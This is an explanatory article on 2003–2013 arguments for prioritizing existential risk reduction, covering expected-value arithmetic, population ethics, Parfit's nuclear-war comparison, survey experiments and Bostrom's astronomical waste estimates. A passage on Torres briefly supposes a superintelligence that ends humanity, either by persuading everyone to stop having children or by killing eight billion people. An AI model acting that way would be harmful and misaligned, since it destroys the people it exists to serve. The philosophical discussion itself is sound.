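# Arguments for giving priority to existential risk reduction, 2003 to 2013

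## What the arguments say and the ideas they use

An existential risk is a risk that humanity, or the intelligent life that descends from it, will die out early or permanently lose most of what it could have become. Between 2003 and 2013, a small group of philosophers, economists and risk analysts argued that reducing such risks should come before almost every other way of doing good. Some reasoned as moral philosophers and counted future lives, while others used cost-benefit analysis, which compares a public project's costs with its benefits, usually in money. Most of the arguments use the same calculation, which multiplies the amount by which an effort lowers the chance of a catastrophe by the value of the future that the catastrophe would destroy. Most of the disagreement is about what to put into this calculation.

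The line of argument begins with the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), and a year later he compared the loss from settling space late with the loss from never settling it. The American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in 2004, and in 2007 Jason Matheny estimated how cheaply preventing extinction might save lives. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, collected specialists' work on individual dangers. The economist Martin Weitzman published his work on low-probability climate disasters in 2009. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom restated the case around maxipok, the rule of thumb that altruists should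 maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and the philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed widening it to other lasting changes the same year.

### The multiplication

The arithmetic uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A rescue that is certain to save one person has an expected value of one life. A rescue with a one-in-ten chance of saving twenty people, and otherwise nobody, has an expected value of two lives (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0). Someone who ranks choices by expected value would choose the second rescue, even though it has a nine-in-ten chance of saving no one.

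Extinction fits the same scheme. Let *p* be the chance that humanity dies out in the coming century, let *V* be the value of everything that would happen afterwards if it does not, and count the future after extinction as zero. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *p*) × *V*. An effort that lowers *p* by a small amount *d* raises this to (1 − *p* + *d*) × *V*, and the gain is the difference between the two:

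gain = *d* × *V*

The value of cutting the risk by a given number of percentage points does not depend on how large the risk was to begin with. Cutting it from 20 percent to 19 percent is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 2 percent to 1 percent, if *V* is the same.

Suppose an effort lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and extinction would prevent ten trillion future lives, or a hundred million births a year for a hundred thousand years. The effort then saves ten million lives in expectation, although it has only a one-in-a-million chance of making any difference. A health program certain to save ten thousand people would have a thousandth of that expected value. Greaves (2023) describes this pattern in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, writing that even a tiny cut in the probability of such catastrophes could plausibly score very highly in expected value.

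No one can calculate the chance of human extinction from past human extinctions, so Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the evidence available now. His 2002 paper gives the example of the first atomic bomb test. Before the test, there was some worry that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, the first that people had created, because those deciding whether to go ahead could not yet rule that outcome out.

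### Whether unborn people count

Nearly all of the ten million expected lives belong to people who do not exist yet and never will if humanity dies out. Whether their absence would be a loss is a question in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, gives a simple example. A couple are deciding whether to have a child. Having the child would leave them neither better nor worse off on balance and would harm no one else, and the child would almost certainly have a good life. They decide against it for some unimportant reason. Broome asks whether the world is worse as a result.

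On the total view, the world is worse without the child. Greaves defines this view in *Population axiology* as the claim that one state of affairs is better than another if and only if it contains more well-being in total. The scale of well-being needs a zero, which philosophers usually place at the point where a life becomes worth living, so every life above zero adds to the total. If the child's life would have come to 70 units and nobody else's would have changed, the world without the child is worse by 70. Greaves notes that the couple have not necessarily done wrong, because a ranking of outcomes gives at most some moral reason to have children, and other reasons can easily override it. Broome, however, thinks it is surely wrong, other things being equal, to leave the world less good than it might have been.

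On a person-affecting view, the couple's decision not to have a child makes the world no worse. Such a view holds that an act matters morally only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and the decision affects none of them. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed this in an often-quoted line: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome sets out two of Narveson's arguments for this neutrality in Broome and Morton (1994), *The Value of a Person*. The first is that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and existing is not better for the child than never existing, because if the child never exists there is no one for whom things go worse. The second is that people owe their moral duties to particular individuals, and a couple who decline to create a child have failed nobody. The neutrality has a limit, since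 most people would say that the couple ought not to have a child if they knew it would live a short life of nothing but pain.

This way of counting is also common outside philosophy. When a government makes its roads safer, some of the people it saves go on to have children, and their descendants eventually far outnumber the people saved. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, observes that economists routinely leave these descendants out when they put a value on road safety. He traces the habit to the same intuition that the couple's case brings out.

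Extinction raises the couple's question for every later generation at once, and the two views give very different totals. On the total view, the one-in-a-million effort is worth ten million lives. If only people alive today count, it is worth one millionth of about eight billion lives, or eight thousand, which is still a large number but one that other public programs might match. Person-affecting views also differ from one another. Some philosophers count only people who already exist, and others count everyone who will exist whichever option is chosen, so Greaves is right that the approach's implications for extinction are not obvious.

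Each view has a well-known problem. The total view leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any world of very happy people, there is a better world with many more people whose lives are all barely worth living. The problem with neutrality appears when the couple can have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with a better life. If adding a child leaves the world equally good, then both worlds with the child are as good as the childless world, and therefore as good as each other. That is plainly false, since one of them is better for the child and worse for nobody. Broome finds the intuition very attractive but concludes that it must be rejected as a claim about which outcomes are better. Defenders have tried other versions, such as the claim that worlds with different populations cannot be ranked against each other.

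Greaves and Ord describe the continuation and expansion of humanity as extremely important on the total view, but as matters of relative indifference on the average view, which ranks outcomes by well-being per person. Formal proofs have shown that no theory can meet every condition most people would want, so choosing between these views partly means choosing which unwelcome result to accept.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

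Writers on the subject use three terms that are easy to confuse. Extinction is the simplest, though the survival of the biological species is not quite what matters. If humans gradually evolved into something else, or changed themselves through technology, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without anything of value being lost. Bostrom therefore refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life".

An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Bostrom's 2002 definition covered any outcome that would annihilate this life or permanently curtail its potential. The 2013 version added the word "premature" because physics will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does. Bostrom counts a civilization that makes good use of its time and lasts until the universe runs down as an existential success.

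Extinction is only one of the four classes into which he divides existential risks. The other three turn on technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the most that could feasibly be reached in economic productivity and control over nature:

- In *permanent stagnation* humanity survives but never gets there, for example because civilization collapses and does not recover.
- In *flawed realization* it gets there in a form that wastes most of the possible value and cannot be put right. Bostrom's example is a rich world run by machines that have replaced people and have no conscious experience.
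- In *subsequent ruination* it gets there in good order and later loses its prospects for good.

Greaves gives examples that are closer to present worries and don't involve human extinction. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level forever, a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

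A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may recover. According to Baum's (2009) review of their 2008 volume, Bostrom and Ćirković set the threshold at roughly ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage. Both world wars killed more people than that. Bostrom lists a world war with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, among the global disasters that humanity could survive and recover from. He calls them "endurable", and adds that the word does not mean they are acceptable or minor.

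A global catastrophe therefore differs from an existential one mostly in what happens afterwards, and people living through the event may be unable to tell which it is. Greaves points out that if a worldwide dictatorship looks permanent but falls after sixty years, it was never an existential catastrophe under a definition based on actual loss. She leans toward definitions based on expected loss, under which the event can qualify because of what it makes likely. The same problem of foresight affects the multiplication, because preventing a global catastrophe counts for the full value of the future only to the extent that the catastrophe would have led to a permanent loss.

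### What the answer depends on

Five questions settle how large the product comes out. The table changes one figure at a time in the example of the one-in-a-million effort.

| Change to the example | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| None: ten trillion future lives, all with equal weight | 10 million |
| The future holds 10¹⁶ lives | 10 billion |
| Only the eight billion people alive now count | 8,000 |
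| Lives count for 1 percent less with each year that passes before they begin | about 10,000 |
| The effort lowers the risk by one in a billion | 10,000 |
| A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction remains in every later year | about 100,000 |

The figure of 10¹⁶ lives is Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the size of the future. He assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, each living for about a century. His lower bound rises to 10³⁴ years of human life if humanity settles other parts of the universe, and to 10⁵⁴ years if future minds run mainly on computers. The row with the 1 percent reduction represents social discounting, the practice in economics of giving later costs and benefits less weight in public decisions.

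Bostrom reports that people who had examined the question typically put *p*, the total existential risk in this century, at 10 to 20 percent, and he warns that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. But *p* cancelled out of the sum, which depends on *d*, the change in probability that a particular treaty, laboratory rule or research grant would bring about. A high *p* does not guarantee a large *d*. Bostrom had already allowed for this in 2002, when he wrote that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if people's actions can make its probability significantly greater or smaller.

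The last row concerns continuing risk, the chance of extinction that remains in each later period after one danger has passed. *V* is an expected value, an average over all the futures humanity might have if it survives the present danger, and some of those futures are short. If the yearly risk were one in a thousand, humanity would last about a thousand more years on average, and only about a hundredth of the ten trillion lives would be lived. A constant yearly risk therefore reduces the sum in the same way as a constant discount rate, even for someone who thinks that a life in the distant future matters as much as a life today.

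## Parfit and Sagan on killing everyone, 1982 to 1984

One of the two numbers in the multiplication is *V*, the value of the future that extinction would destroy. The best-known argument that *V* is very large contains no count of future lives. On the last two pages of the main text of his book, Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks his readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive.
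3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit assumes that each outcome is worse than the one before, and asks which of the two differences is greater. He supposes that most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. He believes that the difference between that war and extinction is "very much greater".

Counting deaths does not support Parfit's answer that the second step is larger. With eight billion people alive, the first step, from peace to a war that kills 99% of people, adds 7.92 billion deaths. The second, from that war to one that kills everyone, adds 80 million, so the first is 99 times as large. Anyone who thinks the second step is larger must be counting something else, most obviously everything that the survivors' descendants would go on to do. The comparison assumes that the survivors could recover.

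Parfit gives two supports for his view. One is the length of time at stake. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of this possible history lasted one day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. (Ten thousand years out of a billion comes to about nine-tenths of a second.)

Parfit's other reason is the value of what could fill that time, and he expects two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians care about the sum of happiness, which extinction would cut enormously. The second group sees little value in a mere sum and cares instead about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just worldwide community. They would see extinction as a great loss because the highest achievements of these kinds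 still lie ahead. Parfit's example is ethics without religion, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

The second group matters because its members need not accept the total view. But their reason for avoiding extinction does not grow with the number of future lives, and it may not depend on humanity lasting a billion years. Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* develops a related idea from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, that extinction any time soon would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. If people could finish that business, this reason for carrying on would presumably weaken once they had.

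### Nuclear war and the people who would never be born

Two American writers had drawn a similar distinction shortly before, with the arms race in mind. In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) describes two catastrophes. In the first, billions die but a few million survive on a habitable planet, and the species may one day recover. In the second, a substance sterilizes everyone but does no other harm, so humanity gradually dies out without anyone dying early. Schell calls the loss of the species a "second death", separate from the deaths of all the individuals, and fears that people stunned by billions of deaths would fail to notice it.

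Schell also concluded, as Parfit did not, that people should treat a possible extinction as if it were certain. The risk of extinction may be a fraction, he wrote, but the stake is "humanly speaking, infinite", and a fraction of infinity is still infinity. By this reasoning, half of infinity and one billionth of infinity are equally large, so a treaty that made extinction a million times less likely would not reduce the expected loss. Anyone who wants to compare ways of reducing the risk needs a finite figure for the stake.

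The astronomer Carl Sagan had worked with colleagues on the climate after a nuclear war, and Sagan (1983), *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, explains their results to readers of *Foreign Affairs*. The United States and the Soviet Union then had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons. Smoke from burning cities and dust from the explosions would block sunlight for months, and the cold would destroy most farming in the Northern Hemisphere. Several hundred million deaths had until recently seemed a reasonable upper limit, but a group of forty biologists who assessed the findings said that no one could exclude the extinction of *Homo sapiens*.

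Some people replied that the difference between several hundred million deaths and everyone's death was only a factor of ten. Sagan objected that they were counting only those who would die in the war. He estimated that some 500 trillion people are still to come, assuming that the population stays constant, that people live for about a hundred years, and that humanity lasts ten million years, roughly the typical span for a successful species.

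Sagan's figures are consistent. Ten million years contain 100,000 lifetimes of 100 years, and multiplying these by five billion people, slightly more than the population at the time, gives 500 trillion. Sagan concluded that the stakes of extinction are a million times greater than those of a war that kills hundreds of millions, which matches the ratio for a war with 500 million deaths. In Parfit's comparison, the same count would make the second step about 100,000 times as large as the first. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, thinks Sagan was probably the first to calculate how many future people there could be.

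Sagan's total depends heavily on the assumption that humanity would otherwise last ten million years, with no later disaster ending it sooner. Bostrom's most cautious figure, 10¹⁶ lives, is twenty times higher because he assumes a hundred times as many years and a fifth as many people. Whether the missing people are a loss is a separate question, on which the total view and person-affecting views disagree. Sagan offered the count only as something he would include if extinction had to be measured in numbers. He also named other measures of the loss, including culture, science, the evolutionary history of the planet, and the significance of the lives of ancestors who had contributed to their descendants' future.

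In the debate about nuclear deterrence, people argued over whether it was better to live under communist rule than to die in a war ("better red than dead"). McMahan (1986) found this question too narrow, perhaps above all because it leaves out how a nuclear war would affect future generations.

### Testing Parfit's guess about most people

Parfit gave no evidence for his claim about what most people believe. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested it with slightly different outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. They replaced "peace" because the word has pleasant associations, and lowered 99 percent to 80 to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference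 was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

Parfit had guessed correctly. In the British sample, 213 of the 257 people who saw this plain version gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those 213 thought the step to extinction was the greater one. Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile, much as in Schell's example. A third kept the original deaths but asked people to remember the long-term consequences, including the chance of recovery and a long future if anyone survived. The last described a very long future, better than today "in every conceivable way", which humanity would reach even after losing 80 percent of its people.

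The table shows what percentage of those who gave the expected ranking judged the step to extinction to be the greater one. The two smaller groups saw only the first and last versions.

| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | US sample (855) | Oxford students (196) | People whose top cause is existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | | |
| Sterilization | 47 | 29 | | |
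| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | | |
| Long and very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect what would come afterwards. The reminder alone produced roughly half of the total shift in the British sample and slightly less in the American one. The rest came from the description of a wonderful future, but that version also guaranteed recovery, so the experiment does not show how much the quality of life contributed on its own. The sterilization result is weaker than it looks, because the American increase over the plain version could be due to chance.

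Texts like these may also hint at the expected answer, since a reader who learns that war, crime and sadness have ended can guess what the question is about. The experiment shows that many people change their judgment when they think about the future, but not which judgment is right. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful reflection might bring people closer to Parfit's view. In the British and American samples, people who did better on a short test of resisting a tempting first answer were somewhat more likely to agree with him. The 71 people devoted to existential risk came from an effective altruism newsletter and related groups, where many had probably met the argument before.

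In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people on how bad extinction would be and how much priority they gave to preventing it, but did not repeat the three-outcome question. Between 66 and 70 percent of participants in the United States and China said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. When 251 Americans ranked eight public issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another study, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value did not change the priority that people gave to extinction. It did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century, to 5 percent, compared with 12 percent in the untrained group. Coleman and colleagues offer several explanations for the unchanged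 priority, including that people's priorities are relatively fixed or that they could not apply the lesson to extinction.

### Whether extinction is bad beyond the deaths

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view think extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. People who hold a further-loss view, such as Parfit, think it is worse than that. A third group, the pro-extinctionists, think the resulting empty world is an improvement, although nearly all of them oppose killing anyone to reach it.

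Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. The main argument for it is that once everyone is gone, nobody is left to be harmed by humanity's absence. Torres applies the view to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, while doubting predictions that one will destroy humanity. If it persuaded everyone, with good arguments and without coercion, to have no children, and the species died out over 120 years, then on an equivalence view nothing bad would have happened. If it instead killed eight billion people violently, that would be the worst catastrophe possible, and the victims' knowledge that everything was ending might add a despair that other disasters do not cause.

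Further-loss theorists reply that peaceful extinction would be terrible too. Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. These theorists can also reply that the argument from harm is the person-affecting view applied to a whole species, so it faces Broome's objection to neutrality about creating people.

The disagreement matters in practice when a smaller disaster is more likely than a total one. Suppose a government can remove either a 2 percent chance of a war that kills 99 percent of people or a 1 percent chance of one that kills everyone. Removing the first saves about 158 million lives in expectation and removing the second saves 80 million, so an equivalence theorist would remove the first. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people count, and humanity would recover from the first war, removing the second risk saves another five trillion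 lives in expectation.

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that it does not matter, from an impersonal point of view, exactly when humanity disappears. One reason is that some generation will be the last whatever anyone does, and delaying extinction shifts the hardships of being last to different people. Lenman still thinks it reasonable to want humanity to continue, for personal and local reasons. People want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want children, although this wish should give way if the successors would suffer badly.

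An obvious reply is that every person also dies eventually, yet dying at twenty is worse than dying at eighty. But the twenty-year-old exists and loses sixty years, whereas people who are never born lose nothing. Keeping the comparison requires either accepting the total view or holding that something else of value is lost when humanity ends.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler looks for that loss in what living people already value. In a passage that Torres quotes, he argues that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last, and that extinction would end everything people value that depends on human activity, from graceful dancing to friendship. He also argues that many people would become despondent if they knew the end was near. An equivalence theorist can accept this second point, since the despair would harm living people and a sudden extinction would not cause it. That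 objection does not apply to the first point, but the first point has little bearing on a future so distant that people may no longer value the same things.

The philosopher Johann Frick thinks humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth sustaining for its own sake. Someone who values a cathedral wants it to go on standing, but does not conclude that the world should have as many cathedrals as possible. Frick can therefore agree with Parfit about the second step without having to say that creating happy people is good in itself. However, his argument gives no clear reason to treat a future with 10¹⁶ people as twenty times as valuable as Sagan's, so it supports Parfit's comparison better than it supports multiplying value by the number of future people.

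Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, grants that views of this kind are initially more plausible than the view that only the welfare of future lives matters. He rejects them because the value of humanity's existence will sometimes conflict with that welfare, and he thinks they cannot plausibly settle such conflicts. If humanity could survive only in lives full of pain, for example, Frick would have to say how much pain its survival was worth. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, points out that Frick asks what the "survival of humanity" means but gives no positive answer. The answer matters if machines or greatly altered descendants replace *Homo sapiens*. Torres notes that on Bostrom's broad definition of humanity, a superintelligence that killed everyone and carried on might itself count as humanity, in which case humanity would not have gone extinct.

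The welfare view has trouble accounting for the quality of the future. Owen Clifton points out in a 2025 paper that losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one does not, even though the dystopia may contain more net happiness.

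## Bostrom's astronomical waste argument, 2003

Sagan reached his figure of 500 trillion future people by assuming a constant population. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked how many people could live if humanity settled space, and he began with the effects of delay rather than extinction. Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it, and nobody can recover the light that has escaped. If an advanced civilization could use that energy to support happy lives, each year of delay means fewer such lives can be lived. Bostrom called this loss astronomical waste.

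### How many lives a century of delay costs

Bostrom confined his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He took the computing power that a civilization could run there and divided it by the amount that one human mind needs:

- 10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations a second from each star = 10⁵⁵ operations a second
- 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain = 10³⁸ minds at any one time

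If each mind lives for about a hundred years, a century of delay costs about 10³⁸ lives.

Counting all 10¹³ stars assumes that settlers can reach them and that nobody else is using them. Bostrom took the figure of 10⁴² operations from a manuscript by Robert Bradbury on "Matrioshka brains", hypothetical nested shells of computers that would surround a star and run on its light. Building one would take machines that assemble materials atom by atom, which the engineer Eric Drexler had described in 1992. The figure of 10¹⁷ operations a second for the human brain is a high estimate. Bostrom also cites a lower one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which would raise the estimated number of lives.

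The most disputed assumption is that a computer doing what a brain does would have a mind with experiences that matter. For readers who doubt this, Bostrom gives a second estimate that counts only biological humans. If an average star could support ten billion of them, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each lived for a century, or about 3.2 billion seconds, every second of delay would lose about 3 × 10¹³ potential lives, roughly four thousand times the number of people now alive.

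Both estimates also assume that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom thinks a civilization capable of settling a supercluster could probably make them so. In *Astronomical Waste*, a blog post about the paper, the investor Peter (2007) considers the Malthusian objection that lives in the distant future will be barely worth living. He thinks the chance of such a future would have to be well above 50 percent to change the conclusion much. This is right if those lives would have almost no value, since a 50 percent chance of worthless lives only halves the expected total. His reasoning doesn't hold for lives full of suffering, which on the total view would subtract from that total.

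### Ćirković's estimate

Bostrom had a predecessor in the astronomer Milan Ćirković, later his co-editor. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* opened an online symposium in June 2002 with a paper by each of them, as Walker (2002) announced in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*. Bostrom's paper was an earlier version of his article in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*. Ćirković's *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* estimated that a century's delay would lose about 5 × 10⁴⁶ lifetimes, a figure Bostrom cites as at least 10⁴⁶.

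Ćirković started from the light of the supercluster's stars, which he took to be a trillion times as bright as the Sun. He then worked out how many bits of information a civilization could process with a century of that light. Physics sets a minimum energy for each bit, and the minimum falls with the temperature of the computer. Ćirković supposed that the computers would be about as cold as the faint radiation that fills space, 2.73 degrees above absolute zero, which gives 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits. He assumed that the civilization would put a tenth of the energy to use, and divided by 10²³ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of a human being:

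0.1 × 5 × 10⁷⁰ ÷ 10²³ = 5 × 10⁴⁶

Ćirković's figure is 500 million times Bostrom's. If one operation uses one bit, most of the gap comes from the computers, since Ćirković's would process about 160,000 times as much in a century as Bostrom's. The rest comes from how much computation each allows for a life. Bostrom's estimate for a brain is 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²⁶ in a hundred years, some 3,000 times what Ćirković allows for a whole person. Bostrom wanted a lower bound, and he objected that no known technology comes near using the stars' energy as efficiently as Ćirković assumed.

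Ćirković concluded that humanity should hurry to colonize space. He imagined a civilization whose astronomers believe their universe has unlimited resources and see no reason to rush into space. They discover, as real astronomers recently had, that the universe's expansion is accelerating and that distant regions are moving permanently out of reach. Ćirković expected such a civilization to start settling other stars and galaxies early. He warned that too much caution about colonization could deprive humanity of a "substantial fraction" of all the moments of experience it might have had. His argument assumes that a civilization would want to maximize the number of such moments. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, a longer version of the argument, he calls this assumption a working hypothesis whose validity is highly uncertain.

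### Trading delay against risk

Bostrom's own numbers seem to support the same advice. On the biological estimate, settling the supercluster one second earlier would add some 30 trillion lives, which no ordinary charity could match. A utilitarian might therefore put all her effort into speeding up technological progress.

Bostrom rejects this conclusion because humanity might never settle space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nobody could realistically change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. In his example, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

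The figure follows from a short calculation. Ord's *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* provides a convenient picture for it, in which a curve shows how much value humanity realizes at each moment and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Suppose that this value is negligible until humanity settles space, and then stays at *v* a year for *T* years until the stars run down. The whole area is *v* × *T*. A delay of *D* years cuts a strip worth *v* × *D* from the start, while extinction removes everything. Raising the chance of reaching the settled era by a small amount *dp* therefore adds *dp* × *v* × *T* in expectation. The gain and the loss are equal when

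*D* = *dp* × *T*

With *dp* at 0.01 and *D* at ten million years, *T* must be a billion years. The break-even delay is slightly longer than ten million years, because a delay loses value only if humanity survives. If the chance of survival is about 80 percent, an increase of one percentage point offsets a delay of about twelve million years.

The exchange rate does not depend on the value *v*, so it is the same whether the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ minds or 10²³ people. Anyone who doubts Bradbury's computers, or even the idea of counting lives, can still accept the rate if each settled year adds about the same value and *T* is very long. If humanity's life on Earth before settlement also has substantial value, the rate favours safety even more, because extinction would destroy that value and a delay would not.

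The size of the population matters for a different comparison, between existential risk and everything else that a utilitarian might do. A billion years at 10²³ lives a century comes to 10³⁰ lives. Lowering the risk by one in a trillion would then save 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive. So a total utilitarian has two reasons to ignore other aims: delays of decades hardly matter next to small changes in risk, and benefits to the present generation hardly matter next to the settled future. Bostrom concludes that the utilitarian command to maximize expected well-being comes down in practice to "Minimize existential risk!" and that standard utilitarians should focus all their efforts on it. (Utilitarians who count only people already alive need another calculation, because a long delay would outlast everyone they count.)

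The rule depends on how much the same effort would achieve if applied to safety or to speed. With *T* at a billion years, bringing settlement forward by one year is worth as much as lowering the risk by one in a billion. Safety work takes priority because people can plausibly lower the risk by far more than that with the effort it would take to gain a year. Bostrom supports this by comparing timescales, but nobody has measured how much the effort would achieve in either case.

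The calculation also does not settle whether slower or faster development is safer. Ćirković expected civilizations that had not yet spread through space to be more prone to existential risks, so he thought a late start added to the danger. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* attributes most of the risk to new technologies, so on its account acceleration is itself dangerous. Both positions are compatible with Bostrom's rule, since under each a change of pace matters mainly for its effect on risk.

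### The assumptions Bostrom relaxes

Bostrom thinks his argument also applies to people who aren't strict utilitarians. The conclusion still follows for someone who values friendship, character or the appreciation of beauty as well as happiness, provided that value adds up across people and a good life does not count for less because many others exist or because it comes later.

He then weakens both conditions. Value need not add up perfectly. For example, if diversity is part of what makes a world good, the ten-trillionth inhabited planet may add little diversity, but the total value can still be enormous if some other significant part of the good keeps growing with the number of people. This does not hold on views where no part of the good grows with the number of people, such as the average view.

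Bostrom also says that the argument can accommodate some discounting of the future, but the amount has to be very small. If each year counts for a fixed percentage less than the year before, that percentage takes over the role of *T*. At 1 percent a year, a one-point cut in risk is worth only about one year of delay. At a thousandth of a percent it is worth about a thousand years, which still outweighs any delay that people could plausibly cause. To preserve ten million years, the rate could be no higher than about one part in a billion a year. (A continuing risk of extinction shortens *T* in the same way.)

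Bostrom sets aside the problem that people's actions might affect an infinite number of others. In a footnote he says that utilitarians usually reject discounting, but that this possibility may force them to compromise. If the total is infinite whatever anyone does, adding or removing 10³⁸ lives leaves it unchanged, so comparing totals can't show which choice is better. Schell had faced a similar difficulty when he called the stake in extinction infinite.

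### Later estimates of what a year costs

Bostrom's example implies that a year of delay reduces the future's value by about one billionth. Later writers have tried to estimate this share directly and put it lower.

In the blog post *Astronomical waste*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) reasons that because the universe has existed for at least ten billion years, he does not expect the value within reach to shrink by more than about one part in ten billion each year. This is a rule of thumb about processes that have already lasted a long time, and on its own it could easily miss something new. However, the observed rates at which the universe expands and stars burn their fuel seem consistent with it, as EA Forum notes. The same entry estimates that failing to use the universe's resources for a decade would lose about a billionth of all attainable value, while the expected loss from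 a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over that decade would be a thousandth, a million times as much.

The philosopher Toby Ord used cosmology to estimate the loss. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of any light sent from Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region still within reach the affectable universe. It has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Measured on a scale that ignores the expansion, the radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the volume lost each year is three times the fraction of the radius lost, or 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in five billion.

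In absolute terms, humanity loses about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second, but Ord sees no need to rush. Ord (2020) had already argued in *The precipice* that "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters". A delay of a million years forfeits 0.02 percent of the galaxies, and it takes about 50 million years to lose 1 percent. Ord says that waiting one year would be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chance of surviving until departure, the speed of spacecraft or what the settlers go on to achieve by one part in five billion. By this measure, a century of caution loses one part in 50 million, which is hard to reconcile with the substantial fraction that Ćirković feared.

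| Source | Share of the future that one year of delay costs | Delay worth a one-point cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's example | about 1 in 1 billion | about 10 million years |
| Ord | about 1 in 5 billion | about 50 million years |
| Christiano | at most about 1 in 10 billion | at least about 100 million years |

The rows measure slightly different things. Bostrom counted starlight going unused inside one supercluster, and Ord counted galaxies that leave humanity's reach. Ord's approach also shows why Bostrom's formula fails for very long delays. The smallest stars should burn for trillions of years, and if *T* were one trillion, a single percentage point would be worth ten billion years of delay. After a delay that long, according to Ord, about 80 percent of the galaxies would be out of reach.

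Settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as at full light speed, but they would lose nearly the same proportion of it by waiting. A different cosmology could change that proportion. Ord's limits follow from the standard model, in which the expansion of the universe accelerates forever, and he acknowledges some evidence that casts doubt on it.

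All these estimates assume that a later start to space colonization would not change when humanity ends, which would not always be true. Ord shows in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the case for speeding up progress depends on whether doing so also brings forward the end of humanity. If civilization ends because of something it eventually invents, reaching that invention a century later may postpone the end by a century too. The total value of the future is then the same, and the delay loses nothing. Ord thinks that people know too little about how humanity will end to say which case is real. This uncertainty weakens the argument for speeding up progress but not the argument for reducing existential risk.

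### If the stars already have owners

Other civilizations could make the count wrong. Partly for this reason, Bostrom chose the Virgo Supercluster, explaining in a footnote that the larger the region, the less certain anyone can be that no other civilization will have settled much of it first. By Ord's figures, the affectable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so the supercluster contains at most a hundred-millionth of the stars humanity might reach. Ćirković assumed that humans are the first technological civilization in the supercluster.

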